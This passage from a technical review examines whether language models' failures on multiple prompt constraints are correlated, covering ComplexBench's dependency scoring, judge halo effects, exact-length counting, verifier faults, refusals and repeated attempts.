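Part of the disagreement also comes from the choice of constraints. Several instructions in the stacking benchmark determine the format of the whole response, and the JSON instruction alone conflicts with nine others. Vasileva's final pool never requires the whole response to be JSON, although two of its constraint types require JSON somewhere in the text. Constraints that overlap in meaning can produce much higher correlations than she found. For Mixtral, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* reports a correlation of 0.40 between describing a product's features correctly and substantiating every claim. The paper singles out correlations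 above 0.2 in absolute value, so it shows that strongly correlated pairs exist but not how common they are.

Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that when instructions differ in kind and difficulty, the effect of their number is hard to separate from the effect of their composition. This problem affects both benchmarks. His own test uses only rules that replace a given word with another in a meaningless text, and they are designed not to affect one another. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov still had to allow for differences in difficulty between requests and for answers that collapsed partway through, so removing conflicts between rules does not by itself make their failures independent.

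A paired design would do more to settle the disagreement. *ReFormBench* (2026) uses 5,000 instructions that set three constraints each. It compares one response to the full instruction with three separate responses to the same task, each under a single constraint. For each task, it multiplies the estimated chances that the three separate responses pass, then averages the products across tasks. This average already reflects any tasks that make all three constraints hard. Any remaining difference between it and the pass rate on the full instruction comes from combining the constraints in one response, either through interference or through correlation within that response. Recording the success rate for each constraint in the full instruction would help separate these two causes.

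### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The nearest comparison is a 2026 test by Xu and colleagues of 14 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B, which Vasileva did not test. When the number of format constraints rose from one to three, the Claude and open-weight models each kept about a third of their initial success rate, whether they started at 16% or 41%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept about half.

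The product rule predicts a much larger difference between strong and weak models. A model that meets each constraint 41% of the time should meet three together at 17% of its single-constraint rate, while a model that starts at 16% should keep less than 3% of its initial rate. If failures were independent, the weak model could keep a third of its initial rate only if its rate for each constraint rose from 16% to about 38% in longer lists. The average rate over all models changed far less, staying between 33% and 40%. Correlation is the more likely explanation, although Xu and colleagues' filter for solvable tasks may have made the longer lists somewhat easier.

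They also tested the same models on requirements of meaning and style, such as keeping a persona or writing for a particular audience, with up to 20 per task. Language models judged most of these. In tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, the models met all of them 28% of the time. The models met between 84% and 93% of individual requirements, depending on the size of the task. If failures were independent, those rates would mean meeting all of 17 requirements between 5% and 29% of the time. The observed rate is near the top of this range, which suggests positive correlation but does not establish it. The judge also assessed all its items for a task in one call, so its errors may have been correlated.

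None of these studies tested a model released since September 2026. Vasileva's results give little reason to assume that newer models will fail more independently, since GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus had the highest success rates in that study and still showed clear evidence of clustering.

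## What happens when one constraint depends on another?

Some constraints can be met only if another is met first, so failing the first means failing both. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke et al., 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark built around such dependencies, with 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes/no questions for scoring the responses. Its 19 kinds of constraint fall into four types: lexical (use a keyword), format (return JSON, stay under a length), semantic (keep to a style or topic) and utility (answer in the right language, get the facts right).

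What sets ComplexBench apart from IFEval is how it combines the constraints:

| Composition | Example |
|---|---|
| And | Summarise a news story in bullet points, in at most 100 words. |
| Chain | Introduce the *Mona Lisa* by giving its date, then its background, then its impact. |
| Selection | Describe a painting in English if it shows an animal, and in Chinese if it does not. |
| Nested | Classify a customer's comment. If it is negative, find the reason, and choose the next task according to that reason. |

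Independence is a reasonable starting hypothesis only for constraints joined by And. For example, a summary can exceed a 100-word limit and still use bullet points as required. In a Chain, a later task may build on the text written for an earlier one, so an early mistake can spoil both. In a Selection, a response that takes the wrong branch usually misses everything the right branch required.

Even an And item can contain a trade-off. One ComplexBench instruction requires a blog post of fewer than five sentences and at least 250 words, so the sentences must average more than 60 words.

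### How ComplexBench turns answers into a score

The scoring has five steps:

1. For every constraint and composition in an instruction, annotators write a yes/no question and list the other questions on which it depends.
2. If a program can check the question, a language model copies out the relevant part of the response and the program checks it. In a sample of 200 instructions, this applied to 17% of the questions.
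3. For the remaining questions, a language model reads the response and answers yes or no.
4. A yes becomes a no if any question on its list of prerequisites received a no.
5. The score is the share of all questions that end with a yes.

The thu-coai code repository for *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) includes an item scored with nine questions. The model must decide whether each of two countries has special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) creates. For a country that has them, it must write an application to withdraw funds, in bullet points and at least 300 characters long. For a country without them, it must explain why in at most 100 characters. Four questions depend on the verdict for country A and three on the verdict for country B, so a model that gets B wrong loses four of the nine points,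 one for the verdict and three for the questions that depend on it.

The answer key for this item is doubtful. It requires the answer that country B, a rich IMF member, has no special drawing rights, but the IMF allocates them to rich and poor members alike. A model that answers correctly therefore fails four questions together because of one error in the key.

### What the dependency rule does to the numbers

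Suppose an online shop gives a model this prompt about a bicycle that folds:

> If the bicycle folds, write an advert of at most 60 words that includes the keyword "commute". Otherwise, explain in one sentence why the shop does not stock it.

The judge answers three questions about each response: whether the model chose to write the advert, whether the advert has at most 60 words, and whether it includes "commute". The last two depend on the first. Suppose the judge initially answers yes to each question for 80% of responses, and that its answers to the three questions are independent.

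| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct branch | 80% | 80% |
| At most 60 words | 80% | 64% |
| "commute" | 80% | 64% |
| Average score | 80% | 69% |
| Product prediction | 51% | 33% |
| Joint success rate | 51% | 51% |
| Phi between length and keyword | 0 | 0.44 |

The rule cannot change the joint success rate, because it only alters responses that already contain a "no" answer. But it lowers the success rates for the dependent questions, which lowers the product prediction. The joint rate then exceeds the prediction by 18 points, even though the original answers were independent. Analysts who want to know how the model fails should therefore use the answers from before step 4.

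Those original answers can still be correlated. If a response explains why the shop does not stock the bicycle, it has no advert to check, and Wen and colleagues tell their judge to answer no when what a question asks about is missing. That correlation comes from the structure of the task and would remain under any sensible scoring method.

The rule still makes sense because without it, a response that followed the wrong branch could earn credit for being the right length. Wen and colleagues compared their scores with human preferences on 500 pairs of responses, and the rule raised agreement from 57% to 61%.

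The published formula checks the original answers to the prerequisites rather than the corrected ones. Suppose a Chain has three tasks, each question lists only the one before it as a prerequisite, and the original answers are no, yes, yes. The second answer becomes a no, but the third stays a yes because the original second answer was a yes. A failure reaches the end of the Chain only if the annotators list every earlier question as a prerequisite.

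### Results by composition and depth

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These are the average percentage scores for five of the models. Depth is the number of layers of composition, so a Selection inside another Selection has depth 2.

| Model | And | Chain, depth 1 | Chain, depth 2 | Selection, depth 1 | Selection, depth 2 | Selection, depth 3+ | Selection and Chain, depth 3+ |
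|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 59.2 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 76.9 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 57.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 68.6 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 80.2 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 49.1 |

Every model scored highest on And. Scores usually fell with depth, although Qwen1.5 7B did slightly better on deeper Selection items. The deepest groups are small, with 46 Selection items and 55 that mix Selection with Chain.

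Wen and colleagues read the decline as evidence that models struggle with complex compositions, but the dependency rule accounts for some of it. A Selection item of depth 1 has 2.91 questions on average. If one of these asks about the branch and the others depend on it, a model that would answer each question correctly with chance a, independently, should score

(a + 1.91a²) ÷ 2.91

If a is GPT-4 Turbo's And score of 88.1%, its predicted score on simple Selection is 81.2%, and it scored 81.5%. Dependence between the questions could therefore explain its whole decline from And to simple Selection. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the same calculation explains only about half of the decline. With just 80 items at this depth, chance could shift any of these scores by several points.

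According to Harada and colleagues, Chain, Selection and nested items also contain more constraints than And items, and their tasks may be harder. Chain items do contain more constraints, with five or six each against four for And. But simple Selection items contain only two, although their prompts are more than twice as long.

Wen and colleagues also tried splitting each instruction into steps and giving them to GPT-3.5 Turbo one at a time. The model's score on And instructions stayed the same, since there was nothing to split, while every other score fell by 3 to 7 points. They suggest that errors accumulated from one turn to the next. If so, the parts of a prompt still depend on each other when they are given separately.

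Failures can also depend on each other across prompts. ComplexBench groups versions of a Selection instruction that have the same branches but differ in which branch is correct. In a separate test, a model passes a group only if it meets every requirement in every version. With two versions and two branches, a model that always took the first branch would choose correctly in one version but never in both, whereas a model that chose at random would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo passed 14.9% of the groups with nested Selections, and the smaller models passed none.

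### Later models and benchmarks

*CCR-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, tested eight models on 55 tasks drawn from real use. The models did consistently worse on the 19 tasks with nested workflows, but there are too few tasks to separate the effect of nesting from the difficulty of the tasks themselves.

Other successors address the question less directly. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that interact across a conversation, using about 1,100 dialogues. GPT models were better at remembering earlier information but less effective when they had to withhold private details, which suggests a possible trade-off between the two kinds of requirement. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that extra training raised the score of one of the latest models on the ComplexConstraints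 benchmark from 27.3% to 35.5%. These overall scores do not distinguish between compositions.

### Are failures independent within the And items?

No published study appears to have tested this, and it can't be determined from the average score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1% on And items, which have about four questions each. That average is compatible with a joint success rate anywhere from about 52% to 88%, and independence would give 60%.

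A test requires the judge's answer to every question about every response. thu-coai released the responses of all 15 models and a script that produces these answers. AIMS's *ComplexBench*, an entry in a Stanford collection of evaluation data, also contains the responses but lists the original judgments as unavailable. Anyone could rerun the judging for the And items, about 29,000 answers across the 15 models, and then apply a permutation test. A newer judge model might give different answers from those behind the 2024 scores.

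Failures can be correlated even when the scoring items do not depend on each other. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several cognitive skills, requires each item to be independent of the others. This rules out correlation caused by a dependency rule, but a response based on a misreading of the task can still fail every item.

### When the judge adds correlation

A judge that finds fault with one part of a response may mark down the rest as well. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, and it makes failures look more correlated than they are.

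Suppose a model meets each of four constraints 80% of the time, independently, so that it meets all four in 41% of responses. The judge scores 90% of the responses correctly but marks every constraint as failed in the other 10%, chosen at random. The measured rate for each constraint falls to 72%. Multiplying the four measured rates predicts a joint rate of 27%, but the measured joint rate is 37%. Phi between any two constraints rises from 0 to 0.29 solely because of the judge's errors.

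The risk is greatest if the judge answers all the questions in one call, because each answer can influence the next. Wen and colleagues tried this but chose one question per call, which agreed better with human graders. Rao and Callison-Burch also used separate calls for the main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), to avoid halo effects. Some risk remains with separate calls because the judge still sees the whole response each time, so the same flaw may affect several answers.

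*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in model judges, including Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B, that scored several traits of student essays. After a statistical adjustment, the typical correlation between traits was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The judges therefore showed no more halo than the more halo-prone human. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment. The unadjusted correlations were mostly due to real differences between essays, so a high phi between a judge's verdicts is not by itself evidence of a halo effect.

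Adding a second judge may help less than it seems. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 96% of these errors, whereas independent mistakes would have matched 50% of the time.

Judging errors can also hide correlation. The ComplexBench judge agreed with humans on 88% of questions. If its errors were random, they would scatter failures across responses and pull phi towards zero. Judges that are too lenient overstate the joint rate. The best check is to score responses with programs wherever possible and compare the results with the judge's on the same responses.

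### When one success leads to another

Success on one constraint can also make success on another more likely. In *SANZARU*, Li, An and Du (2026) had teams of three AI agents defuse simulated bombs by cutting the right wires. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another has the manual but can only gesture, and the third can cut the wires but cannot see. The gestures have no fixed meaning, so the team must first agree on a code, such as one hand sign per wire.

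Averaged over seven models, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the bomb required a single cut. If cuts were independent, teams would have succeeded on five-cut bombs 0.79⁵, or 31%, of the time, but they succeeded 52% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that a team that has completed one cut can reuse its code for the others. If the first cut succeeds 79% of the time, each of the other four must succeed about 90% of the time to give 52%.

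The 31% prediction, though, comes from pooling models whose success rates differ widely. With one cut, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded every time and Qwen 3.8 Flash 56% of the time. Raising each model's rate to the fifth power and averaging the results gives 43%. That figure is probably too high, because each rate is based on nine attempts and the fifth power exaggerates lucky results. The fair prediction lies between 31% and 43%, so carry-over may explain only part of the gap. The bomb with five cuts also has more wires, a larger manual and a longer time limit.

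Two bombs whose wires change places after a cut allow a cleaner comparison. Both have five wires and the same kind of manual, but one requires two cuts in 10 rounds and the other four cuts in 20. Teams succeeded 73% of the time on each. If the second pair of cuts had been as risky as the first, success on the four-cut bomb should have fallen to 53%, or to 61% when calculated model by model.

The recorded failures support this explanation. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash, about three quarters of losses came from failures of communication, mostly because the team never established a shared code. Such a team would probably fail at every cut, whereas a working code solves the hardest part of each one. The cuts are repeated steps in a game rather than constraints on a single text, but a Chain prompt could produce the same pattern if its later tasks reuse something the model worked out in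 the first.

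## Do length, counting and exact-format constraints fail together?

Length, counting and exact-format constraints do not generally fail together. Two of them tend to fail in the same response when their verifiers depend on the same property, such as the number of sentences. Otherwise their failures are close to independent. Models do badly on many of these constraints, which gives some support to the common view that they fail together. In the stacked prompts of Anand and Chattaraj, compliance fell most for format and length instructions and least for rules about particular words. But two constraints can both fail often without failing in the same responses.

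The common view also mixes two claims. The first is that models weak at length limits are also weak at counting and formats. The second is that a response that misses its length limit is more likely to break its format too. Only the second correlation affects how often a given model meets every constraint.

### Are models that are weak at one weak at the others?

Counting repeated symbols looks like a stable ability. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured the longest string of identical items that a model usually counts correctly. They made 11 versions of the test by changing the symbol or the separator, and 16 models ranked in much the same order across them.

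Control over output length is less uniform. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to summarise government reports in a set number of sentences, words or tokens. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

| Model | Within 10 tokens of target | Within 10 words of target | Exact sentence count |
|---|---|---|---|
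| Qwen3 4B | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15% | 6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 14% | 47% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the worst of the three models at hitting a token target and the best at the other two tasks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but if all three tasks relied on a single skill at controlling length, the ranking would not reverse.

A model can be good at producing formats and bad at counting. In Vasileva's 2026 tests, Grok 4.1 produced a required JSON description of a scene 98.5% of the time when that was the only constraint, but it never hit an exact character count. She did find that models with low scores on tables, bullet lists and code blocks also had low scores on two reasoning tasks that require JSON. She attributes this to shared output features, but average scores can only show how models differ, not whether a response with a broken table also has broken JSON.

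### Which constraints fail in the same response?

Vasileva's phi coefficients address this question directly, because each describes a single model's responses before she takes the median. Against an average of 0.067, three pairs stand out:

| Pair of constraints | Phi | What both depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown table and bullet list | 0.517 | document format |
| Exact sentence count and acrostic | 0.501 | number of sentences |
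| Integers with a given sum and a set number of distinct numbers | 0.490 | numbers in the text |

She then grouped the constraints by the output feature that each verifier checks and, separately, by category, such as structural, lexical or numerical. If a grouping captures what makes constraints fail together, phi should be larger within groups than across them.

| Grouping | Average size of phi within groups | Across groups | p-value |
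|---|---|---|---|
| By output feature | 0.113 | 0.058 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| By category | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.227 |

The structural category is the closest match to the supposed family of length, counting and exact-format constraints. It covers exact counts of words, characters, sentences, lines and paragraphs, plus a rule about sentence lengths. Pairs of constraints within it have an average phi of 0.039, below the average for all pairs.

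Very low success rates may keep that figure low. The models met the exact word count and the exact character count at most 15% of the time, and when two constraints have success rates of 14% and 54%, phi cannot exceed 0.37. The p-value for output features is too low because the test treats the pairs as independent, although each constraint appears in many of them.

The average of 0.113 within the output-feature groups is still modest. Most of the pairs come from one group of 14 constraints that all depend on sentences, but not always on the same aspect of them. For example, an extra sentence breaks an exact sentence count but can still satisfy a rule that every sentence must have at least eight words.

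The evidence for a shared feature is weaker for the pair with the highest phi, the table and the bullet list, than for the other two pairs. A response can contain a perfect bullet list and a faulty table, so neither verifier's result determines the other's. The models met these constraints 94% and 99% of the time when each was given alone, so many of their failures in longer prompts may come from refusals or missing answers, which would lack both the table and the list.

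### One extra sentence, three failures

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a folding bicycle in exactly five sentences. The first letters of the sentences must spell DREAM, and the number of words in each sentence must form a sequence that reads the same in both directions. This response meets all three constraints:

> Daily trips get easier. Riders fold the frame in ten seconds. Everything locks with one lever. A small bag holds the whole bicycle. Most trains accept it.

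The five sentences have 4, 7, 5, 7 and 4 words. If the model adds "Order yours today.", that one sentence breaks all three constraints, because there are now six sentences, the first letters spell DREAMO instead of DREAM, and the word counts are no longer symmetrical. The text would still meet a 60-word limit, which is also a length constraint, because it has only grown from 27 words to 30.

Suppose that in 20% of its responses a model adds a sentence that breaks the length, counting and exact-format constraints, and that in the rest it meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently. It then meets each constraint in 72% of all responses. If the constraints were independent across all responses, it would meet all three in 37% of them, but it does so in 58%. The correlation (phi) between any two constraints is 0.64.

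The exact sentence count and the acrostic overlap even more closely in Vasileva's prompts. Her compatibility checker allows the pair only if both require the same number of sentences, so a correct acrostic should guarantee a correct count. A phi of about 0.5 is therefore lower than the overlap might suggest. It would arise if a model got the sentence count right half the time but the acrostic right only a fifth of the time. Most acrostic failures would then not be due specifically to an extra or missing sentence, since wrong first letters are enough to cause a failure.

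A broken format can also cause length constraints to fail. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven leading models on prompts whose constraints apply to particular parts of a response, such as a headline of at most 60 characters inside a JSON object. If the verifier cannot parse the JSON, it cannot find the headline, so it marks every constraint inside the object as failed. Suppose a model produces valid JSON 90% of the time and, when it does, meets each of two length limits inside it 90% of the time, independently of the other. Phi between the two limits is then 0.47, solely because both depend on valid JSON. In the JSON cascade described earlier, by contrast, producing valid JSON made other constraints fail.

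### How close are the failures?

Counting constraints often fail by a small margin, while format constraints tend to pass or fail completely. Each of Vasileva's verifiers gives a partial score as well as a verdict. A 48-word response to a request for exactly 50 words, for instance, scores about 0.96 but fails. The averages over the whole test were:

| Constraint | Partial score | Passed | Gap in points |
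|---|---|---|---|
| Every word within a set range of lengths | 97% | 47% | 50 |
| No word used twice | 79% | 28% | 50 |
| Word count divisible by a given number | 58% | 22% | 36 |
| Exact sentence count | 74% | 54% | 20 |
| Markdown table | 69% | 64% | 5 |
| Bullet list with an exact number of items | 70% | 67% | 3 |
| JSON description of a scene | 68% | 68% | 0 |

The verifiers define partial success differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is hard to explain by a single kind of failure.

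Claude 4.7 Opus narrowly failed a prompt that asked for seven sentences whose word counts mirror each other. It drafted sentences, counted their words and revised them, but its final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three matching pairs were off by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed the same test by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. That copying would have broken a rule against repeating any two-word sequence, so a model that relies on it would tend to meet one constraint by breaking the other.

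The gap is even wider for longer texts. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked models for passages with exact lengths ranging from 1 to 1,000 words. They also tried a prompt that told the model to print a countdown number before each word, and removed the numbers before checking the length.

| Model | Exact count | Average deviation | Exact count with countdown | Average deviation with countdown |
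|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 4% | 51.2% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 24% | 94.2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 59% | 78.0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 147% | 86.8% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 49% | 83.1% | 7% |

With an ordinary prompt, o4-mini missed the exact count in more than half of its responses, although its average error was only 4%. That accuracy would be excellent for a user who needs roughly 500 words, but a verifier that requires exactly 500 would fail most of the responses.

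### Why are exact counts hard?

A language model writes one token at a time, and tokens do not correspond neatly to words or characters. Ordinary text does not include a running word count, so the model has to work it out from the text. It also has to finish its last sentence exactly when the count reaches the target, and it cannot go back to remove a word.

Smaller units are harder to count, probably because a text contains more of them. In Vasileva's study, models met exact sentence counts 54% of the time, but exact word and character counts at most 15% of the time.

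Research on the internals of models suggests that they estimate length rather than count it exactly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The model does this mainly with attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head covers a different range of distances from the line break. If a head does not detect the break within its range, the current token must be at least a certain number of tokens into the line, and the head adds roughly that number times the average token length. The outputs of several heads add up to a character count that can be close but not exact, because it relies on average token lengths.

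Models also seem to lose some information about the count before they answer. Dai and Fan tested 205 models and found that accuracy collapsed abruptly beyond a certain length, typically about 50 items and never more than 627. In six open-weight models, they could still detect a rising count in the early layers beyond that length, but the signal in the last layer fell as the true count rose. The models were counting items in the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about how well models control the length of their own writing.

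Xiao and colleagues asked models how long their own summaries were, and the errors grew with the length of the text. They then added an external counter that paused the model after each sentence and inserted the running total. With the counter, Qwen3 8B hit the exact sentence count on government reports 79% of the time, up from 36%, and came within 10 words of a target 48% of the time, up from 6%. Much of the problem was therefore that the model lacked an accurate count, rather than that it could not act on one. Word counts remained harder even with the counter, perhaps because a sentence can overshoot the target before the next update.

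Training can also improve length control. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained four small Qwen and Llama models to hit length targets and to count the words in their own responses, which raised average scores on three length benchmarks by about 21 points. The best reinforcement learning method without the counting task came within 5 points of that, so practice at counting explains only a small part of the gain. The reward increases steadily as the length approaches the target. A 95-word response to a request for 100 words gets 95% of the full reward, which encourages near compliance more than exact compliance.

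### Have reasoning models narrowed the gap?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, hit exact word counts more often, but the improvement varies greatly. In Xie and Lee's tests, o4-mini hit 42% of its targets and GPT-4.1 hit 2%, although the two models differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 hit 14%, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek-V3. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 32B raised its rate from 0.6% to 5.6%, but its average deviation also rose, from 49% to 68%.

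Dai and Fan tested how well 77 models count identical symbols with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that written notes don't help because nothing links a note to a particular item in a row of identical ones. But when a model writes its own text, it can number each word as it goes, as the countdown prompt makes it do.

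With the countdown, o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers, so its average deviation rose even though it hit the exact length more often. The numbers would also break a ban on digits or a requirement for valid JSON, unless the user removes them afterwards. It is also unclear how much the countdown helps, because the paper gives GPT-4.1's rate of exact counts on another set of questions as 96% in one place and 75% in another. Xie and Lee published these results in August 2025, so newer reasoning models may perform differently.

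### How much of the correlation comes from the verifiers?

Some measured failures are errors by the checking program, not the model. Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 recheck samples of near misses (failures with a partial score of at least 0.8) and then confirmed the flagged errors by hand. For three constraints on the order or length of sentences, 33% to 59% of the sampled failures were false, because the program that splits responses into sentences had treated JSON objects, tables and bullet lists as prose. These percentages are rough, since each round of checking covered only 10 to 20 failures, and they do not apply to failures with lower partial scores.

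Such a fault creates false correlation between failures. Suppose the bicycle prompt also asks for a table, and the model adds a correct one after its five correct sentences. If the program counts the table as a sixth sentence, it reports failures on the same three constraints as it would if the model had added "Order yours today."

Vasileva corrected the fault and rescored six constraints before her final analysis. Her list of corrected verifiers doesn't include the exact sentence count or the acrostic, so the phi of 0.501 between them may still partly reflect false failures. The models met these constraints 54% and 50% of the time, respectively. If their failures were otherwise independent, the fault alone would have to cause false failures on both constraints in about a third of responses to produce a phi of 0.5. That seems high, but prompts that could trigger the fault are common. Ignoring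 the compatibility checks, about 22% of four-constraint prompts and 56% of eight-constraint prompts that include this pair would also require a table, a bullet list or JSON.

Verifiers can also create false trade-offs. In an earlier version of the benchmark, some prompts required a numbered list but banned digits. Models wrote "one" and "two" instead, but the list verifier recognised only numerals, so a model that obeyed the ban failed the list constraint even if its items were in the right order. Vasileva found 126 such cases and now excludes this combination.

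The scoring program also sometimes extracted the wrong section of a response, a fault that affected every constraint at once and at least 7,581 verdicts before it was corrected. Anand and Chattaraj changed 8% of their verdicts after a pilot audit and later fixed an error in their title-length verifier. When they compared 19 verifiers with about 500 human labels, 18 matched the labels every time.

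One could measure the remaining effect of the sentence-splitting fault directly by recalculating phi for the sentence count and the acrostic using only prompts without tables, lists or JSON. If phi stayed near 0.5, the correlation would come from the responses themselves.

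## Do failures cluster by prompt or by the model's state?

Failures cluster mostly by prompt. A model that fails a prompt usually fails it again on the next attempt, and it often fails reworded versions too. Many refusals and cut-off answers probably also recur whenever the model gets the same prompt, though they look like accidents of a single response. There is little evidence from models' internals, and most of it concerns one instruction at a time.

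### Refusals, stray text and cut-off answers

In Vasileva's 2026 tests, GPT-5.2 failed 81% of the satisfiable prompts. About half of those failures were refusals, so it refused roughly 40% of all satisfiable prompts. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 38%. Only 17% of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals, so it refused about 6% of satisfiable prompts. Vasileva suggests that stronger models are better at telling a hard prompt from an impossible one.

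A refusal can break a constraint by accident. Vasileva sorted failures to avoid a banned letter by cause. Refusals made up about 90% of these failures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and none for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. The models that refused used the banned letter while explaining why the task was impossible. Her count may include some deliberately impossible prompts, for which a refusal is the right answer. The same explanation could easily obey a ban on digits or on a particular word. Because a refusal leaves out required elements such as a table and a bullet list, those requirements fail together, but refusals can also create a negative correlation between those requirements and the bans that the explanation obeys.

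Text that the model adds around its answer is another common cause. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the verifiers checked the whole response. Models often obeyed a rule and then broke it by adding a note such as "I avoided the letter 'j'". Such notes caused 65% of the scoring errors that Vasileva found in that version, and 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the forbidden letter. A single note can break several constraints at once, because it can also repeat a word, contain a digit and change the word count.

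Vasileva fixed this by telling models to put their answer between tags and scoring only the text inside. But this introduced another common cause of failure, because the program scores everything the model wrote, including any reasoning, when the tags are missing. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags in at least 90% of responses, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used them in 73%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%.

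DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same published score, 22.4%, for single constraints and for whole prompts. For the two rates to be equal on the same prompts, every response would have to meet all of its constraints or none, so 78% of responses would have to meet none. Vasileva attributes the match to the 27% of responses without tags, which tend to fail every constraint, but those responses can't fully explain it.

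The match seems to depend heavily on how the scores are averaged. A prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times in the single-constraint rate but only once in the joint rate. If every prompt counted equally, DeepSeek would meet about a third of its constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro's single-constraint rate would likewise rise from 42% to about 55%, well above its joint rate of 39%.

Comparing against the product prediction avoids this problem. The predictions below use each model's average rate at every k, and the ranges cover plausible ways of distributing the prompts across values of k.

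| Model | Responses with tags | Product prediction | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 24–27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 16–19% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 6–8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | at least 90% | 19–22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | at least 90% | 16–18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 14–16% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has by far the largest surplus, which fits Vasileva's account that its cleanly tagged answers tend to meet every constraint. If all its complete successes came from tagged responses, 84% of its tagged responses met every constraint. Llama 3.1 405B, which always used the tags and hardly ever refused, has no surplus. Kimi K2.6 has none either, even though it omitted tags, but most of its successes came on prompts with one constraint, where no surplus is possible. The surplus is small for the two GPT models that refused most often, perhaps because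 they mainly refused prompts with long lists of constraints, which add little to either figure.

The output limit matters too. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384. With the lower limit, it would have ranked tenth of the 15 models instead of second. In a follow-up test, raising only the limit let DeepSeek V4 Pro meet four constraints together at least half the time, up from two. So some of what looked like interference between constraints was the model reaching its output limit.

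A cut-off answer can still satisfy some constraints. The scoring program accepts an opening tag without a closing one, so a required keyword near the start still counts. But if the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, there is no answer to extract, and the verifiers check the reasoning instead.

### Five attempts at the same prompt

These tests can't show whether a refusal or a missing tag would recur, because each model answered each prompt once. Repeated attempts can. If a model meets every constraint with chance p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

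1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The gain from making five attempts instead of one is largest when p is 33%, where it reaches 53 points. The peaks of 51 to 54 points that Vasileva predicted for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick are therefore about as large as the formula allows. The peaks she observed were far lower, at 22 to 24 points.

The five responses to a prompt were almost always different texts, so the repeated failures were not just the same answer generated again.

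The prediction uses one value of p for every prompt, and this alone can explain the shortfall. Suppose a model never succeeds on 44% of prompts and succeeds 59% of the time on the rest, and that its attempts are independent. A single attempt succeeds on 33% of prompts, and at least one of five attempts succeeds on 55%, a gain of 22 points. In the beta-binomial model, the same gain requires a correlation of about 0.55 between attempts at the same prompt, which is far higher than the average correlation between constraints within a response.

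The two correlations can differ this much because they measure different things. Suppose a shop asks a model to describe many bicycles, each within a word limit and in lowercase. The model always keeps to the word limit for half of the bicycles, but in only 20% of attempts for the other half. It follows the lowercase rule at the same two rates, but a bicycle that makes one rule hard is no more likely than any other to make the other rule hard.

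| Bicycles | Share | Both rules met in one attempt | Both met in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both rules | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard for one rule | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| Hard for both rules | 25% | 4% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 36% | 63% |

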